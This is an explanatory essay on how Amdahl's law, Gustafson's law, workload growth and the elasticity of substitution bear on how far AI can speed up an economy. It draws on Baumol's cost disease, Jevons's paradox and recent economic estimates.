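# Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law applied to economy-wide AI speedup

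## The two laws and what each holds fixed

Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law are formulas from computer engineering that give the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers at IBM, made the argument behind the first in 1967, against machines that split one calculation among many processors. John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, published the second in 1988, after he and two colleagues had got very good results from such a machine. Under Amdahl's law, the part that stays at its old speed limits the speedup of the whole process. Gustafson replied that people with faster machines take on bigger jobs, which raises the limit.

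An economy that uses artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same problem on a larger scale. AI can write software or search an archive many times faster than a person can, but concrete sets and broken bones heal no faster than before. The two formulas can give estimates of the overall speedup that differ by a factor of ten or more from what look like the same inputs, so the first step is to identify what each assumes.

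### A job with one slow step

Suppose an engineering office needs 100 hours to design a footbridge, 10 for surveying the site and 90 for calculations. The office then buys software that does the calculations 100 times faster. The calculations now take 0.9 hours and the survey still takes 10, so the whole job takes 10.9 hours. That makes the design work 100/10.9, or about 9.2, times faster.

To get the general formula, call the original time 1. Let f be the unaccelerated share, the fraction of the original time that goes to steps the new tool does not speed up. Let s be the acceleration factor, the number of times faster the other steps become. The slow steps still take f. The others used to take 1 − f and now take (1 − f)/s. The new time is the sum of the two, and the speedup is the old time divided by the new:

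Speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

This is Amdahl's law. As s grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/f. For the bridge, f is 0.1, so the ceiling is 10. Software that calculates 10 times faster makes the whole job 5.3 times faster, a factor of 100 gives 9.2, and a factor of 1,000 gives 9.9. Going from 100 to 1,000 saves 49 minutes on a job that took 100 hours before the speedup. The survey originally took a tenth of the total time, but it takes 92 percent when s is 100.

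The share in this example is a share of time. The same arithmetic works for money if f is the slow steps' share of the original cost and s is the factor by which the other steps become cheaper. The slow steps' shares of time and cost can differ, because an hour of a surveyor's work and an hour of computing have different prices. If a job has many steps that speed up by different factors, the new time, as a fraction of the old, is the sum of each step's original share of time divided by that step's factor.

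The formula also treats the survey as a bottleneck, a slow step that limits the speed of the whole because other steps cannot replace it. It does not allow for users shifting towards what has become cheaper, a response that economists measure by the elasticity of substitution.

### What Amdahl argued in 1967

Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40 percent of the instructions in production runs went to what he called data management housekeeping, a share that had barely changed in ten years. He thought a machine dedicated to a single purpose might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. The housekeeping seemed to be sequential by nature, with each operation waiting for the one before, so extra processors would not speed it up. Amdahl concluded that this overhead alone would limit any machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate. These figures follow from the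 formula 1/f, where f is the sequential fraction. Half of 40 percent is 0.2, which gives a ceiling of 5, and a third of 40 percent gives 7.5.

Amdahl also made a second argument, which people who cite the law seldom mention. Real physical problems have irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, and effects spread through them at different rates. Amdahl estimated that these irregularities reduce the performance of a machine built from geometrically arranged processors by between half an order of magnitude and a full one, compared with a regular version of the same problem. His best guess for a typical workload was 25 percent housekeeping, plus another 10 percent of operations that the problem requires to be done in sequence. With f at 0.35 and 32 arithmetic units, the formula gives a speedup of 2.7.

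Amdahl's practical advice was to work on the slow, sequential part. He thought effort spent on parallel speed would be wasted unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much. He believed the sequential part could be improved, since designers had overcome one obstacle after another in the past, but he expected no easy gains: "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks."

The printed paper contains no equation, but Amdahl seems to have had the formula before others put it into print. Sun and Ni's *Scalable Problems and Memory-Bounded Speedup* (1992) credits Willis Ware with turning Amdahl's arguments into a formula, and Los Alamos Science's *The Efficiency of Parallel Processing* (1983) presents it as Ware's model. Yet in *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2007), Amdahl recalled that he had worked out a formula himself for the conference talk, with figures that nobody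 published and that he did not keep. An obituary by a colleague, HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a personal tribute* (2015), agrees that the formula was on the slides. It says Ware printed the formula three years later in a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and named it "Amdahl's law".

His recollection also shows that the disagreement at the time was over the size of f, which can be settled only by measurement. The talk compared a fast single processor with the Illiac IV, a planned machine in which one control unit would drive many arithmetic units. Amdahl remembered that nobody in the audience challenged the formula, though some thought he had set the parallel part of the work too low, at no more than half. He never called the result a law, and he meant it as an upper limit for one kind of machine running under the operating systems of that period.

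Amdahl's law can overstate the speedup because it assumes that dividing the work adds no work. Processors must also synchronise and exchange messages, so Los Alamos Science added a term for this to the denominator. The term usually grows with the number of processors. If it keeps growing, the speedup reaches a peak, after which adding processors makes the job slower.

### Gustafson's reply from 1,024 processors

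Suppose the client in the bridge example still expects the design after 100 hours. The engineer again surveys the site for 10 hours, and the software calculates for the other 90. In that time it does what would once have taken 9,000 hours, and might work through 100 variants of the bridge instead of one. With the old tools, the enlarged job would have taken 10 + 9,000 = 9,010 hours. It now takes 100, so the speedup is 90.1.

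In general, call the running time after acceleration 1, and let f' be the part of it that the slow steps take up. The fast steps take 1 − f'. At the old speed they would have taken s times as long, while the slow steps would have taken just as long as they do now. The enlarged job at the old speed therefore needs f' + (1 − f')s, and since the new time is 1, that is also the speedup:

Scaled speedup = f' + (1 − f')s

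This is Gustafson's law, although Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, credited the formula to E. Barsis, a colleague at Sandia. It is linear in s and has no upper limit.

Gustafson based his law on two observations, and it needs both to hold. He wrote that, outside academic exercises, almost nobody runs a problem of fixed size on more and more processors. Scientists who get a more powerful machine choose a finer grid or more time steps until the program again runs for as long as they are willing to wait, so the running time stays constant and the size of the problem changes. He also observed that the slow parts of a program, such as loading it, do not grow with the problem, at least as a first approximation.

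The evidence came from an NCUBE/ten, a machine with 1,024 processors, each with half a megabyte of memory. Scepticism about such machines was strong enough that Alan Karp had offered $100 for the first 200-fold speedup of a real scientific application on a general-purpose parallel computer. In *Development of Parallel Methods For a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988) used three programs, which simulated a wave passing a reflecting barrier, an unstable fluid flow, and a beam bending under a load. They timed each program on a problem small enough to fit on one processor, and again on a problem that grew with the number of processors.

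| Program | Speedup, fixed problem | Speedup, enlarged problem | Slow share of time after acceleration, enlarged problem | The same share at the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 637 | 1,020 | 0.34% | 0.0003% |
| Fluid flow | 519 | 1,009 | 1.3% | 0.001% |
| Beam | 502 | 1,019 | 0.5% | 0.0005% |

Gustafson's two-page note, published in May 1988, two months before the full paper, has slightly different figures for the enlarged problems: 1,020 for the wave, 1,016 for the fluid and 1,021 for the beam, with slow shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent. The differences do not affect the argument.

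On a grid of 192 by 192 points, the wave program took 12,780 seconds on one processor. A perfect division of the work among 1,024 processors would have cut that to 12.5 seconds, but the measured time was 20.0. Of the 7.5 seconds lost, 4.2 were lost because each processor had a patch of only 6 by 6 points and spent too much of its time starting and stopping short loops. Messages between processors took 2.6 seconds, and loading and output took the rest. For the enlarged problem, the team gave every processor a full patch of 192 by 192 points, making a grid of 6,144 by 6,144. This run took 12,824 seconds, only 44 more than one processor had needed for a single patch, and those 44 seconds were overhead. The team calculated that one processor would have needed 13.1 million seconds, or five months, for the larger grid.

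The speedup of 1,020 compares a real run with a hypothetical one. The five-month run on a single processor never happened and could not have, because the big grid needed 340 megabytes of memory and a single processor had half a megabyte. An economist who asks how long last year's economy would have needed to produce this year's output is using the same kind of hypothetical baseline.

The experiment also differs from Gustafson's formula, which assumes a constant running time. The team instead held constant the problem size per processor and the number of steps to be calculated. A finer grid needs shorter time steps, so the large wave run covered only 1/32 of the physical time that the small one did. The difference is clearer with the beam, because the number of iterations needed for an answer rises with the grid. The largest beam problem would have taken more than a week on all 1,024 processors,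 compared with four and a half hours for the small problem on one. The team reported the beam results per 100 iterations. A scientist who insisted on the original running time would have had to enlarge the problem less.

The speedups in the fixed-size column, 502 to 637, already beat Karp's threshold without enlarging the problem. Under Amdahl's formula, they imply a slow share of about 0.1 percent or less, whereas Amdahl had expected housekeeping alone to stay above 13 percent. A good part of the Sandia result therefore came from careful programmers getting f far lower than he had thought possible. Enlarging the problem roughly doubled the speedup.

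### The same algebra

A few lines of algebra show that Sandia's result did not disprove a basic law of computing. Newspaper stories published within days of the team's award in March suggested that it had, according to a NASA technical report, *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988).

With a slow share of 0.1 and an acceleration factor of 100, Amdahl's law gives 9.2 and Gustafson's gives 90.1. The results differ because the formulas define the slow share differently. In Amdahl's formula, it is the survey's share of the original 100 hours, before the software arrived. In Gustafson's, it is the survey's share of the 100 hours after the software arrived, when the other 90 contain a hundred times as much calculation. At the old speed, this enlarged job would take 9,010 hours, and the survey's 10 hours would be about 0.11 percent of the total. Using that share in Amdahl's formula gives 90.1,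 the same result as Gustafson's.

The conversion works for any values:

f = f' / (f' + (1 − f')s)

Substituting this for f in Amdahl's law gives Gustafson's law. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi 1996) sets out the equivalence and concludes that there is one law with two formulations. Shi also found the confusion in Gustafson's own note, where Gustafson set slow shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent beside Amdahl's curve and asked how the observed speedups could be possible. On that curve, such shares would allow speedups of only about 110 to 200. But the shares came from the parallel runs, after acceleration. Converted to the old speed, they are about a thousand times smaller, and Amdahl's formula then gives the measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,020. Gustafson and colleagues make this conversion for each of the three programs in their longer paper, so they evidently understood the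 point even if the note obscured it.

The two formulas agree about any single job once the share is measured in the same way, so Shi is right about the algebra. But calling them "one law" understates what Gustafson added, because they make different assumptions about what happens to the work when s rises. Amdahl's curve assumes that the work stays the same, so f stays at 0.1 however fast the software becomes. Gustafson's line keeps f' at 0.1, which requires enlarging the job every time the software improves. Measured on the enlarged job at the old speed, the survey's share then falls from 10 percent to 1.1 percent when s is 10, to 0.11 percent when s is 100, and to 0.011 percent when s is 1,000. Amdahl's ceiling of 1/f still holds at each of these points, but it rises as f falls, from 10 to about 900 when s is 100. If the job stops growing, the ceiling stops rising, which is why Shi warned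 against taking Gustafson's straight line to mean that speedup can rise forever.

### Workload growth

Fixed work and fixed time are two cases among many. An office with faster software might try five variants of the bridge, finish early and go home. Sun and Ni supplied the formula that covers such cases. Start from the original job, with slow share f at the old speed, and let G stand for workload growth, the factor by which the quantity of accelerated work rises once it is faster or cheaper. At the old speed the enlarged job would take f + (1 − f)G. At the new speed it takes f + (1 − f)G/s. The speedup is the ratio:

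Speedup = (f + (1 − f)G) / (f + (1 − f)G/s)

If G is 1, the numerator is 1 and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. If G equals s, the denominator is 1 and the formula reduces to Gustafson's law. The new running time then equals the old one, so the slow steps take up the same fraction of it as before. This is how 0.1 could appear in both earlier calculations and mean different things.

For the bridge, with f at 0.1 and s at 100, the results are these:

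| Workload growth G | Hours the job takes now | Hours it would have taken at the old speed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 190 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 19 | 910 | 47.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9,010 | 90.1 |
| 1,000 | 910 | 90,010 | 98.9 |

Much of the gap between the two laws closes well before G reaches s. Ten times as much calculation brings the speedup to 48, more than half of what Gustafson's law gives, and the client still gets the design in a fifth of the old time. In the last row, the office has enlarged the calculation by a larger factor than the software speeds it up. The speedup approaches its limit of 100, but the client waits nine times as long as before. Sun and Ni had such cases in mind, because their G depended on memory rather than on how long users would wait. Every added processor brings its own memory, and in many matrix calculations the arithmetic grows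 faster than the storage. Scientists who fill all the new memory then get a G larger than s, and a longer run.

If G is limited, so is the speedup, however large s becomes. If the software were infinitely fast, the speedup would be 1 + G(1 − f)/f. With f at 0.1, that is 10 if the work stays the same (G = 1), 19 if it doubles and 91 if it grows tenfold. If the client wants two variants and has no use for a third, no improvement in the software can raise the office's speedup above 19. Gustafson's law has no such limit only because it assumes that G keeps growing as fast as s.

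Gustafson's law also assumes that the slow work stays fixed while the fast work grows. One survey can serve a hundred variants of one bridge, but a hundred bridges on different sites need a hundred surveys. If the slow work grows by the same factor G as the fast work, then G appears in every term of the fraction and cancels, leaving 1/(f + (1 − f)/s). The office does a hundred times as much business but is still only 9.2 times faster. Gustafson's law therefore applies only if the added work shares its slow steps with work already under way, so a large increase in output is not by itself evidence for it.

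In the example of the hundred bridges, "speedup" can mean lower latency or higher throughput. Latency is the time from the start to the finish of one project. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, sets the shortest possible latency. Throughput is the number of projects finished per unit of time. An office that hires a second surveyor can finish more bridges a year without finishing any one of them sooner. Engineers treat lower latency and higher throughput as separate aims. *Balancing Amdahl's Law vs. Gustafson-Barsis' Law* (insideHPC, 2013), which reprints a passage by three Intel authors, lists them as different ways to improve a parallel program.

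G was easy to find at Sandia because three scientists chose the size of the grid, and every extra grid point counted as work done. Nobody chooses the size of an economy's workload this way. If AI makes software, legal drafting or drug candidates a hundred times cheaper, buyers may want a hundred times as many, twice as many, or hardly any more. The extra output may need its own building sites and clinical trials, and the hundredth variant of a bridge is probably worth less than the first. Before applying either law, an economist has to estimate how large G would be in an economy where AI has accelerated some of the work and left the rest alone.

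## Why slow tasks can cap the output of an economy

If buyers wanted hardly any more of what AI makes cheap, the workload would barely grow and Amdahl's law would cap the economy's output. The computer scientist Boaz Barak estimated that cap in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, November 2025). He reasoned that if an industry makes up a fraction x of the economy, automating it completely can raise gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) to at most 1/(1 − x) times its old level. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would add about 2 percent to GDP. Barak puts cognitive labour, or desk work, at 30 percent of GDP or more. At 30 percent, automating all of it would multiply GDP by 1/0.7, an increase of about 42 percent, or 3.5 percent a year if it takes a decade.

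This is Amdahl's ceiling of 1/f, where f = 1 − x is a share of cost. Cost suits an economy better than time because adding an hour of nursing to an hour on a rented server gives no meaningful total, while national accounts already add up what people pay for each.

Barak's bound depends on four premises: an economy needs many different tasks to produce its output, AI cannot speed up some of those tasks, more output from the fast tasks cannot make up for too little from the slow ones, and the list of slow tasks does not get shorter.

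### Tasks that need each other

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang illustrate the need for many tasks with an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, they suppose that AI makes writing 100 times faster and leaves construction alone. An essay is a poor substitute for a house, so the economy might only double in size. Amdahl's law gives the same answer if half of all spending goes on buildings, since 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) is 1.98. (A footnote to their essay credits the limit on parallel computing to Gustafson's law, but that limit is Amdahl's.)

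Economists call such tasks weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold had made its rubber sealing rings brittle. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds the supply chains that failed during the Covid-19 pandemic and the machines from the Dutch firm ASML that chip factories depend on.

The economist Phil Trammell doubts that work divides into tasks as neatly as task-based models assume. On Epoch AI's podcast, he gave an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who had to explain something to him by email and then go through it with him on a video call. A language model might have written the email faster and better, but she would have had to learn its wording before the call, which would have taken longer than writing the email herself. Someone who tested the model on emails alone might conclude that it could double her output,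 when it would add nothing. Trammell expects such cases to make the gains from AI arrive later than task-based models predict, and then more suddenly, once one system can handle both the email and the call.

His objection affects how to measure f more than it affects the argument. If Mishkin writes the email because of the call, both tasks belong in the slow share, f, which is then larger than a list of AI's abilities would suggest. When a model can take the call, both tasks leave the slow share, and f falls by their combined amount.

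Economies also invent new tasks, such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, keep a fixed list of tasks in their model and treat inventions as new ways of doing old ones. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. If production came to need an extra task, that task would be another possible weak link and could lower output. Treating inventions as new ways of doing old tasks works better for tractors than for new goods that people want for their own sake. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version with new goods, and report that it complicates the model considerably but gives many of the same predictions.

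### Tasks that stay slow

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep doing for at least several decades: helping a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points to land and natural resources, which AI cannot create, and to the slow pace of organisational and political change. Ramani and Wang think people may value some things because a human made them, and would pay a growing "human premium" for them as machine-made goods became abundant.

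A slow task need not be a bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when people and machines do an unlimited amount of the task or one more unit of it would add an unlimited amount of output. The paper assumes, but does not demonstrate, that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. In its account, people may keep a task merely because automating it costs too much if computing power is finite, but if computing power grows without limit, they keep it only if no amount of computing can do the job. Most of the examples above seem to be too expensive to automate, not impossible, so they would support a ceiling on output that lasts for some decades but not a permanent one.

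In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that inventors will target a task that limits a whole economy because improving it can make them rich. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't account for this, since it spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks. Better machines may also make people more productive at work the machines cannot take over, as a good instrument helps a surveyor. Barak similarly cautions that AI could exceed his own bound by finding ideas that raise productivity in other industries.

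These are good objections to treating the ceiling as a fixed number, but the slow tasks still determine it. If they become m times faster while the others become infinitely fast, the ceiling rises by a factor of m. Suppose f is 0.1 and inventors double the speed of the slow tasks. Amdahl's ceiling rises from 10 to 20 and stays there until those tasks get faster again. In the long run the economy grows as fast as its slow tasks improve, which is why Amdahl told engineers to work on the sequential part.

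### How far cheap work can replace slow work

In Barak's arithmetic, no slow task can be replaced. But a client may accept fewer on-site measurements and more modelling when surveys are expensive and calculations are nearly free. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this willingness. If the price of calculations falls by 1 percent relative to the price of surveys, buyers raise the ratio of calculations to surveys by σ percent. At σ = 0, they keep the ratio fixed. At σ = 1, the extra quantity exactly offsets the lower price, so each kind of work keeps its share of spending.

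Economists usually put this into a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, a formula for total output in which σ has the same value whatever the quantities. Let x be the factor by which the output of the slow tasks rises, and z the factor for the accelerated tasks. Total output then rises by

Gain = (f·x^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − f)·z^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is close to 0, the gain is close to the smaller of x and z, so extra calculations add little without extra surveys. The gain approaches the weighted average f·x + (1 − f)·z as σ becomes very large, because either kind of work can then substitute for the other.

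Now suppose the accelerated work becomes s times cheaper while the economy's total inputs stay the same. By the definition of σ, buyers raise the ratio z/x to s^σ. That ratio is workload growth, measured against the amount of slow work. The inputs also have to add up. The slow tasks take f·x of the original total and the accelerated ones take (1 − f)·z/s, and together these make 1. Replacing z with x·s^σ gives

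x = 1 / (f + (1 − f)s^(σ−1))

Substituting x and z into the production function gives the gain:

Gain = (f + (1 − f)s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

With σ at 0, this is 1/(f + (1 − f)/s), which is Amdahl's law. At exactly σ = 1 the exponent has no value, but the gain approaches s^(1−f) as σ approaches 1. For f = 0.1 and s = 100, the results are these:

| σ | Gain | Ceiling as s grows | Slow tasks' share of spending afterwards |
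|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 10 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 100 | 53% |
| 1 | 63.1 | none | 10% |
| 2 | 90.1 | none | 0.1% |

When σ is below 1, the term containing s approaches zero as s grows, so output cannot rise above a ceiling of f^(−1/(1−σ)). When σ is 1 or higher, there is no ceiling. The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. With f = 0.1 and σ = 0.9, for example, it is ten billion. Showing that σ is below 1 therefore establishes that a cap exists, but not that it is low enough to matter in practice.

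The 90.1 in the last row matches Gustafson's figure from the bridge example because the formula reduces to f + (1 − f)s when σ = 2. However, f here is the share before acceleration.

### Moving people and money to the slow tasks

These gains assume that inputs can move between tasks. At σ = 0.5 and s = 100, x is 5.3. Calculations need far fewer people, and the rest move to surveying, which raises its share of all inputs from 10 to 53 percent. If nobody can move, x stays at 1, z equals s, and the gain falls from 27.7 to 9.2. The gain then can't exceed 10, however large s becomes, compared with 100 when people can move. The ceilings differ by a factor of ten because, if inputs can move, surveying gets ten times as many as before once calculations need almost none.

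If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, speeding up some of them raises output only if workers move from the faster tasks to the slower ones. A hundred times as many calculations, for example, are useless with the same number of surveys. Amdahl's law therefore assumes that people spend the time they save on fast work doing slow work. This may happen by itself in an office where the same engineer does both, but across an economy it may require people to change occupations, for example from programmer to electrician.

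Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from different assumptions about the output of the slow tasks and different choices of σ. Jones and Tonetti hold the output of the slow tasks constant, which makes the ceiling f^(−σ/(1−σ)). They suppose that cognitive work earns a third of GDP, half of what goes to labour, and that machines become infinitely good at it. They report that output rises by 18 percent at σ = 0.3, but their formula gives 19 percent, the figure Conversable Economist takes from Jones's published essay. The rise is 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and 238 percent at σ = 0.75.

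Barak's 1/(1 − x) holds when σ is 0 and all workers move, and also when σ is 0.5 and none do. It is not a general upper limit, because with σ at 0.5 and free movement, automating 30 percent of GDP would roughly double output (1/0.7² ≈ 2.04).

The 19 percent figure also rises once the cognitive workers find other jobs. If all of them move into the remaining tasks and are as productive as the people already there, output rises by 78 percent. If they are only half as productive, it rises by 49 percent. In both cases, the extra workers in the slow tasks add more to output than the unlimited supply of free cognitive work.

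Assuming that workers can move freely between tasks is optimistic over a year or two, because people need training and some slow tasks depend on things in fixed supply, such as land in a city centre. Over a few decades, it is less realistic to assume that nobody moves than to assume free movement. A near-term forecast should therefore start close to the lower ceiling, and a forecast for 2050 closer to the upper one.

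### Baumol's cost disease

In the year of Amdahl's talk, the economist William Baumol described the same movement of labour across a whole country. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides the economy into two sectors. Output per hour grows at a steady rate r in one sector but not in the other, because there the labour is itself what the customer pays for. For example, a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and neither critics nor audiences would welcome an attempt to use less. Baumol conceded that the difference between the sectors is one of degree, since jets shorten a visiting lecturer's journey and broadcasting offers a close substitute for a live performance.

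Wages in the two sectors have to rise roughly together, or the horn players would eventually leave for better-paid work. In the fast sector, higher productivity offsets the higher wages, so the cost of each unit stays level. Nothing offsets them in the slow sector, so the cost of each unit rises at the rate r for as long as the fast sector keeps improving. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* reported that 59 percent of the US economists polled agreed that rising productivity in manufacturing pushes up the cost of services such as education and health care.

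The effect on output depends on how buyers respond to the higher prices. If buyers keep spending the same share of their money on each sector (σ = 1), the slow sector's output shrinks towards zero relative to the fast sector's. Baumol thought this had nearly happened to stately homes, whose running costs had deterred even the wealthy. If buyers keep buying the two sectors' outputs in the same proportions (σ = 0), labour moves out of the fast sector until hardly anybody works there. Total output grows at r times the fraction of labour still in the fast sector, so its growth rate falls towards zero.

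Suppose the slow sector starts with a tenth of the labour and r is 10 percent a year. Total output then grows at 9 percent a year at first. After 46 years, the fast sector's productivity has risen a hundredfold, 92 percent of workers are in the slow sector, and growth has fallen to 0.8 percent a year. Total output is 9.2 times its starting level. Baumol's model with fixed proportions is Amdahl's law with an s that grows over time.

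Nordhaus, in *Baumol's Diseases*, looked for these effects in US industry data from 1948 to 2001. Relative to other industries, stagnant industries' prices rose and their real output fell. Their growing share of the economy also tended to lower overall productivity growth. The fall in relative output suggests that σ is above 0, because buyers switched to other things as prices rose. They switched too little to offset the higher prices, so the stagnant industries' share grew, which suggests that σ is below 1. The inference is loose, since people also buy more health care and schooling as they get richer, whatever the price.

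*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies Baumol's argument to an economy in which machines take over one task after another. People do the remaining tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. Each newly automated task raises the share of spending that goes to automated tasks. But as machines accumulate, their output becomes cheaper, and buyers do not purchase enough extra units to make up for the lower price, which reduces that share. At σ = 0.5, if the set of automated tasks stays the same and capital per worker rises tenfold, spending on automated output relative to spending on the rest falls to a tenth of its earlier level. Further improvements in the automated tasks then affect a smaller part of the economy, and growth comes to depend on what the paper calls "essential and yet hard to improve".

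In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. They eventually do nearly all tasks, but their output settles at about a third of GDP. Workers still earn about two thirds of GDP, from a set of tasks that keeps shrinking towards zero.

That example drops the premise that the list of slow tasks never shrinks, which is the hardest of the four to defend over a long period. A ceiling calculated from today's f applies only to today's list. Growth after that depends on how fast the list shrinks, and models differ on the result. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automation outpaces the Baumol effect even with σ below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), on AI research, describes a case in which the human-only share shrinks too slowly and growth declines. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor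 expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario of Jones and Tonetti, and attributes the difference to earlier automation.

### What economists know about σ

Jones and Tonetti infer σ between tasks from the elasticity between capital and labour, which economists have studied for much longer. They cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues with a mean of 0.3, estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young, and estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval. They regard these as upper bounds on σ. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks that are already automated and also automate more tasks. Both responses raise the measured elasticity between capital and labour, but only the first reflects substitution between tasks.

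For an unaccelerated share of 0.1, that range of estimates leaves the ceiling very uncertain:

| σ | Ceiling if inputs stay put | Ceiling if inputs move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 215 | 2,154 |

Specialists change their minds about which value in this range to use. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 as their main value, but by the end of March they had moved to 0.3. If cognitive work is a third of GDP, that change alone cuts the gain from 50 percent to 19 percent.

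An attempt to estimate σ using tasks that AI might automate gives an even wider range. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes how Barnett had GPT-4o, a language model, classify tasks by whether people could do them remotely. About 34 percent could be done remotely, and Barnett assumed that AI could automate roughly those tasks. He then used the move to remote work during the pandemic to estimate how well remote tasks can replace tasks done in person. If the remote workforce grew a thousandfold, output would rise about 300 times with his optimistic σ of 10, and between 1.5 and 3 times with his pessimistic σ of 0.5. The high value is hard to accept as a measure of substitution between tasks. An accountant who works from home is doing the same task in a different place, which does not show that more accounting can replace plumbing.

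Computers offer a cruder test, but their price has fallen enormously. Jones observes that a desktop machine has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. The share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Jones and Tonetti take the fall as a sign that σ is below 1, since buyers would otherwise have bought enough extra computing to keep the share up. This is the best evidence they offer, because it concerns a technology that resembles AI and does not depend on estimates for capital as a whole.

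The earlier rise needs explaining too, because computing was also getting cheaper in the 1990s. Investors' enthusiasm during the dot-com boom may account for it. The rise would also fit a more general pattern that Trammell describes, in which a new good starts with almost no share of spending. As the good gets cheaper, people at first find so many uses for it that they spend more on it in total, and their spending falls only when they have nearly enough. Demand then behaves as if σ were above 1 at first and below 1 later, which a formula with a constant σ cannot describe. If AI services are still in the early period, estimates from mature industries will understate how much demand for these services grows as prices fall.

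## When doing more of the fast work counts as growth

In economic terms, Gustafson's reply to Amdahl is that when a task becomes s times cheaper, people buy so much more of it that the time they spend on it does not fall.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strong a response this requires. Each 1 percent fall in the relative price of calculations raises their ratio to surveys by σ percent, so a fall by a factor of s raises it by a factor of s^σ. Each calculation now takes 1/s of its old time, so the time spent on calculations relative to surveys changes by a factor of s^σ/s, or s^(σ−1). This equals 1 only if σ is 1. With s at 100 and σ at 0.5, buyers want ten times as many calculations per survey, and the time spent on calculations per survey falls to a tenth. At σ = 1, they want a hundred times as many and the time stays the same. At σ = 2, they want 10,000 times as many and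 the time rises a hundredfold.

Gustafson's law therefore corresponds to σ = 1. This also implies his other observation, that the slow work does not grow with the job. If total inputs and the share going to surveys stay the same, so does the number of surveys.

For the same workload, the constant-elasticity formula gives a gain of 63.1 at σ = 1, while Gustafson's law gives 90.1. The results differ because the two formulas define an increase in output differently.

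### Units, spending and value

Gustafson counted units, but "more" can also mean more spending or more value to users. If σ is 1 and calculations become a hundred times cheaper, the office runs a hundred times as many and spends the same amount on them. Their total value rises by less than a hundredfold, because the office runs the most useful calculations first.

The quantity of AI output is already growing far faster than spending on AI, though spending is also rising quickly. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) estimates that output, adjusted for quality, grows about twentyfold a year. Neither output nor spending measures how much better off users are.

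### Jevons's paradox

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's use of coal, although many people hoped they would make it last longer. Suppose a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron. Profits rise and attract new capital, the price of iron falls, and demand grows strongly. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that together they burn more coal than before, although each burns less.

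Jevons's main evidence was the steam engine. By his figures, engines became at least ten times as efficient in under a hundred years, and coal use grew as they improved. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anybody could afford to run it. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high."

Jevons also excluded household fires from his argument. They burned up to a third of the country's coal, but he thought families could burn less without the savings leading to greater use. He accepted that a single industry might use less coal after an improvement, but expected its cheaper products to stimulate other industries that used more.

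Energy economists call the extra demand a rebound effect, or backfire when it outweighs the saving. If the workload grows by a factor of G, the rebound cancels part of the saving when G is between 1 and s, and all of it when G equals s, which is Gustafson's case. Jevons's paradox occurs only if G is larger than s.

Which of these happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when a price falls by 1 percent. Any elasticity above zero produces some rebound, but total spending on the product rises only if the elasticity is above 1. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) names a gain in efficiency and elastic demand as the two conditions for a direct rebound. It argues that demand for reasoning models, which compute for longer to reach better answers, is elastic without limit because it has no saturation point as long as more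 computing improves performance. But demand could still saturate while performance improves, because a slightly better answer may be worth less to the user than even a small extra cost.

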